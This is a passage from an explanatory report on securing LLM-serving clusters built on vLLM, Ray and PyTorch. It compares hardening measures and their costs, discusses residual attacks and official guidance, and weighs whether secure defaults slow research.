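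In *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) move the low-level part of the GPU driver out of the kernel or confine it with CHERI, a processor design that attaches limits to each pointer. A driver flaw would then give an attacker much less power. CHERI needs special processors, so it can't protect the GPU servers that companies already own.

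### Securing a two-machine cluster

Suppose the shop runs one large model on two rented machines with eight GPUs each. It uses vLLM and Ray 2.60, starts both from the command line with default settings, and has no firewall.

vLLM then answers anyone, because nobody set a key. Ray runs code for anyone who can connect to it. PyTorch's coordination service listens on every network interface by default, as vLLM's guide warns. The engineers could make these changes, starting with the most useful:

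| Change | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Put both machines on a private network and open only the proxy's port | Outsiders' connections to Ray and PyTorch | Engineers need a VPN or tunnel |
| Add a proxy with a login that forwards only chat requests | Strangers' prompts, and calls to functions such as /pause and /update_weights | One more program to maintain |
| Turn on Ray's token | Jobs from other machines on the private network | Everyone needs the token |
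| Approve image sites, turn off redirects and block metadata and other outgoing traffic | Forged requests, theft of cloud credentials, most miners and reverse shells | Someone maintains the lists |
| Accept only safetensors and refuse models' Python files | Code hidden in a downloaded model | Some models will not load |
| Move passwords out of the environment variables | Easy theft of keys from either machine | A separate password store |
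| Run each machine's software in a virtual machine | Most escapes to the host | Up to 18% longer for the first token in Pan's tests |

The first six changes take work but should barely slow the model. The seventh might add up to 91 milliseconds for a customer who now waits half a second for the first token.

Some attacks would still succeed. A customer could send a malicious video that exploits a memory error in the decoder, and the proxy would forward it as an ordinary chat request. The attacker would then control vLLM on the first machine and could use Ray's token to run code on the second. For this reason, vLLM's guide treats a Ray cluster as a single trust domain. The shop should not run another team's confidential work on either machine.

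The private network also doesn't encrypt traffic. vLLM's internal connections don't either, so if the engineers need encryption between the machines, they have to add it with separate software.

### Official advice and what operators do

NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs drivers and the Container Toolkit on a Kubernetes cluster. It needs privileges to load kernel modules and restart system services, so NVIDIA tells administrators in its *Security Considerations* to keep all other users out of the operator's namespace.

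Government advice is similar to the projects' own. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency, CISA and allied agencies recommend running models in hardened containers or virtual machines and setting firewalls to allow only approved connections. This advice is voluntary. The binding rules for US federal agencies, such as the three-day deadlines for Ray and Langflow, concern known flaws and would not have required anyone to close an open Kubeflow dashboard that had no CVE.

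Evidence of adoption is patchy. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day while training AI agents. They compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times and fixed the problems they found. Strong isolation can therefore work at a very large scale, at least for a company that has engineers dedicated to it, as Tencent does.

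A command template in *6x Spark setup*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, is probably close to how small teams work. It makes vLLM listen on every interface, connects the machines with Ray and allows vLLM to run Python files from the model's repository. That may be safe on the author's network, but other people could run the same command on a less protected one.

### Do safe defaults slow research?

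Researchers often start a cluster for one afternoon's experiment, and every token or firewall rule is another thing that can go wrong. Maintainers also have to consider existing users. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, vLLM's developers left a pickle flaw in their old engine because the fix was "fairly invasive" and the engine was already off by default. This was a reasonable use of limited time, and they told the remaining users to rely on a secure network.

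PyTorch's developers leave authorization out of their communication software for performance reasons. Performance is a good reason not to encrypt every message, since encryption takes processor time for each byte, but it is a weaker reason to omit a login, which a program can check once when a connection opens.

Requiring a login doesn't have to make setup harder. Jupyter users only have to click the link it prints, and Ray generates tokens automatically for local clusters. Setup is harder with many machines, because they all need the same token.

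Ray's plan for version 2.61 is a sensible compromise, because researchers on a sealed network can still opt out of the login.
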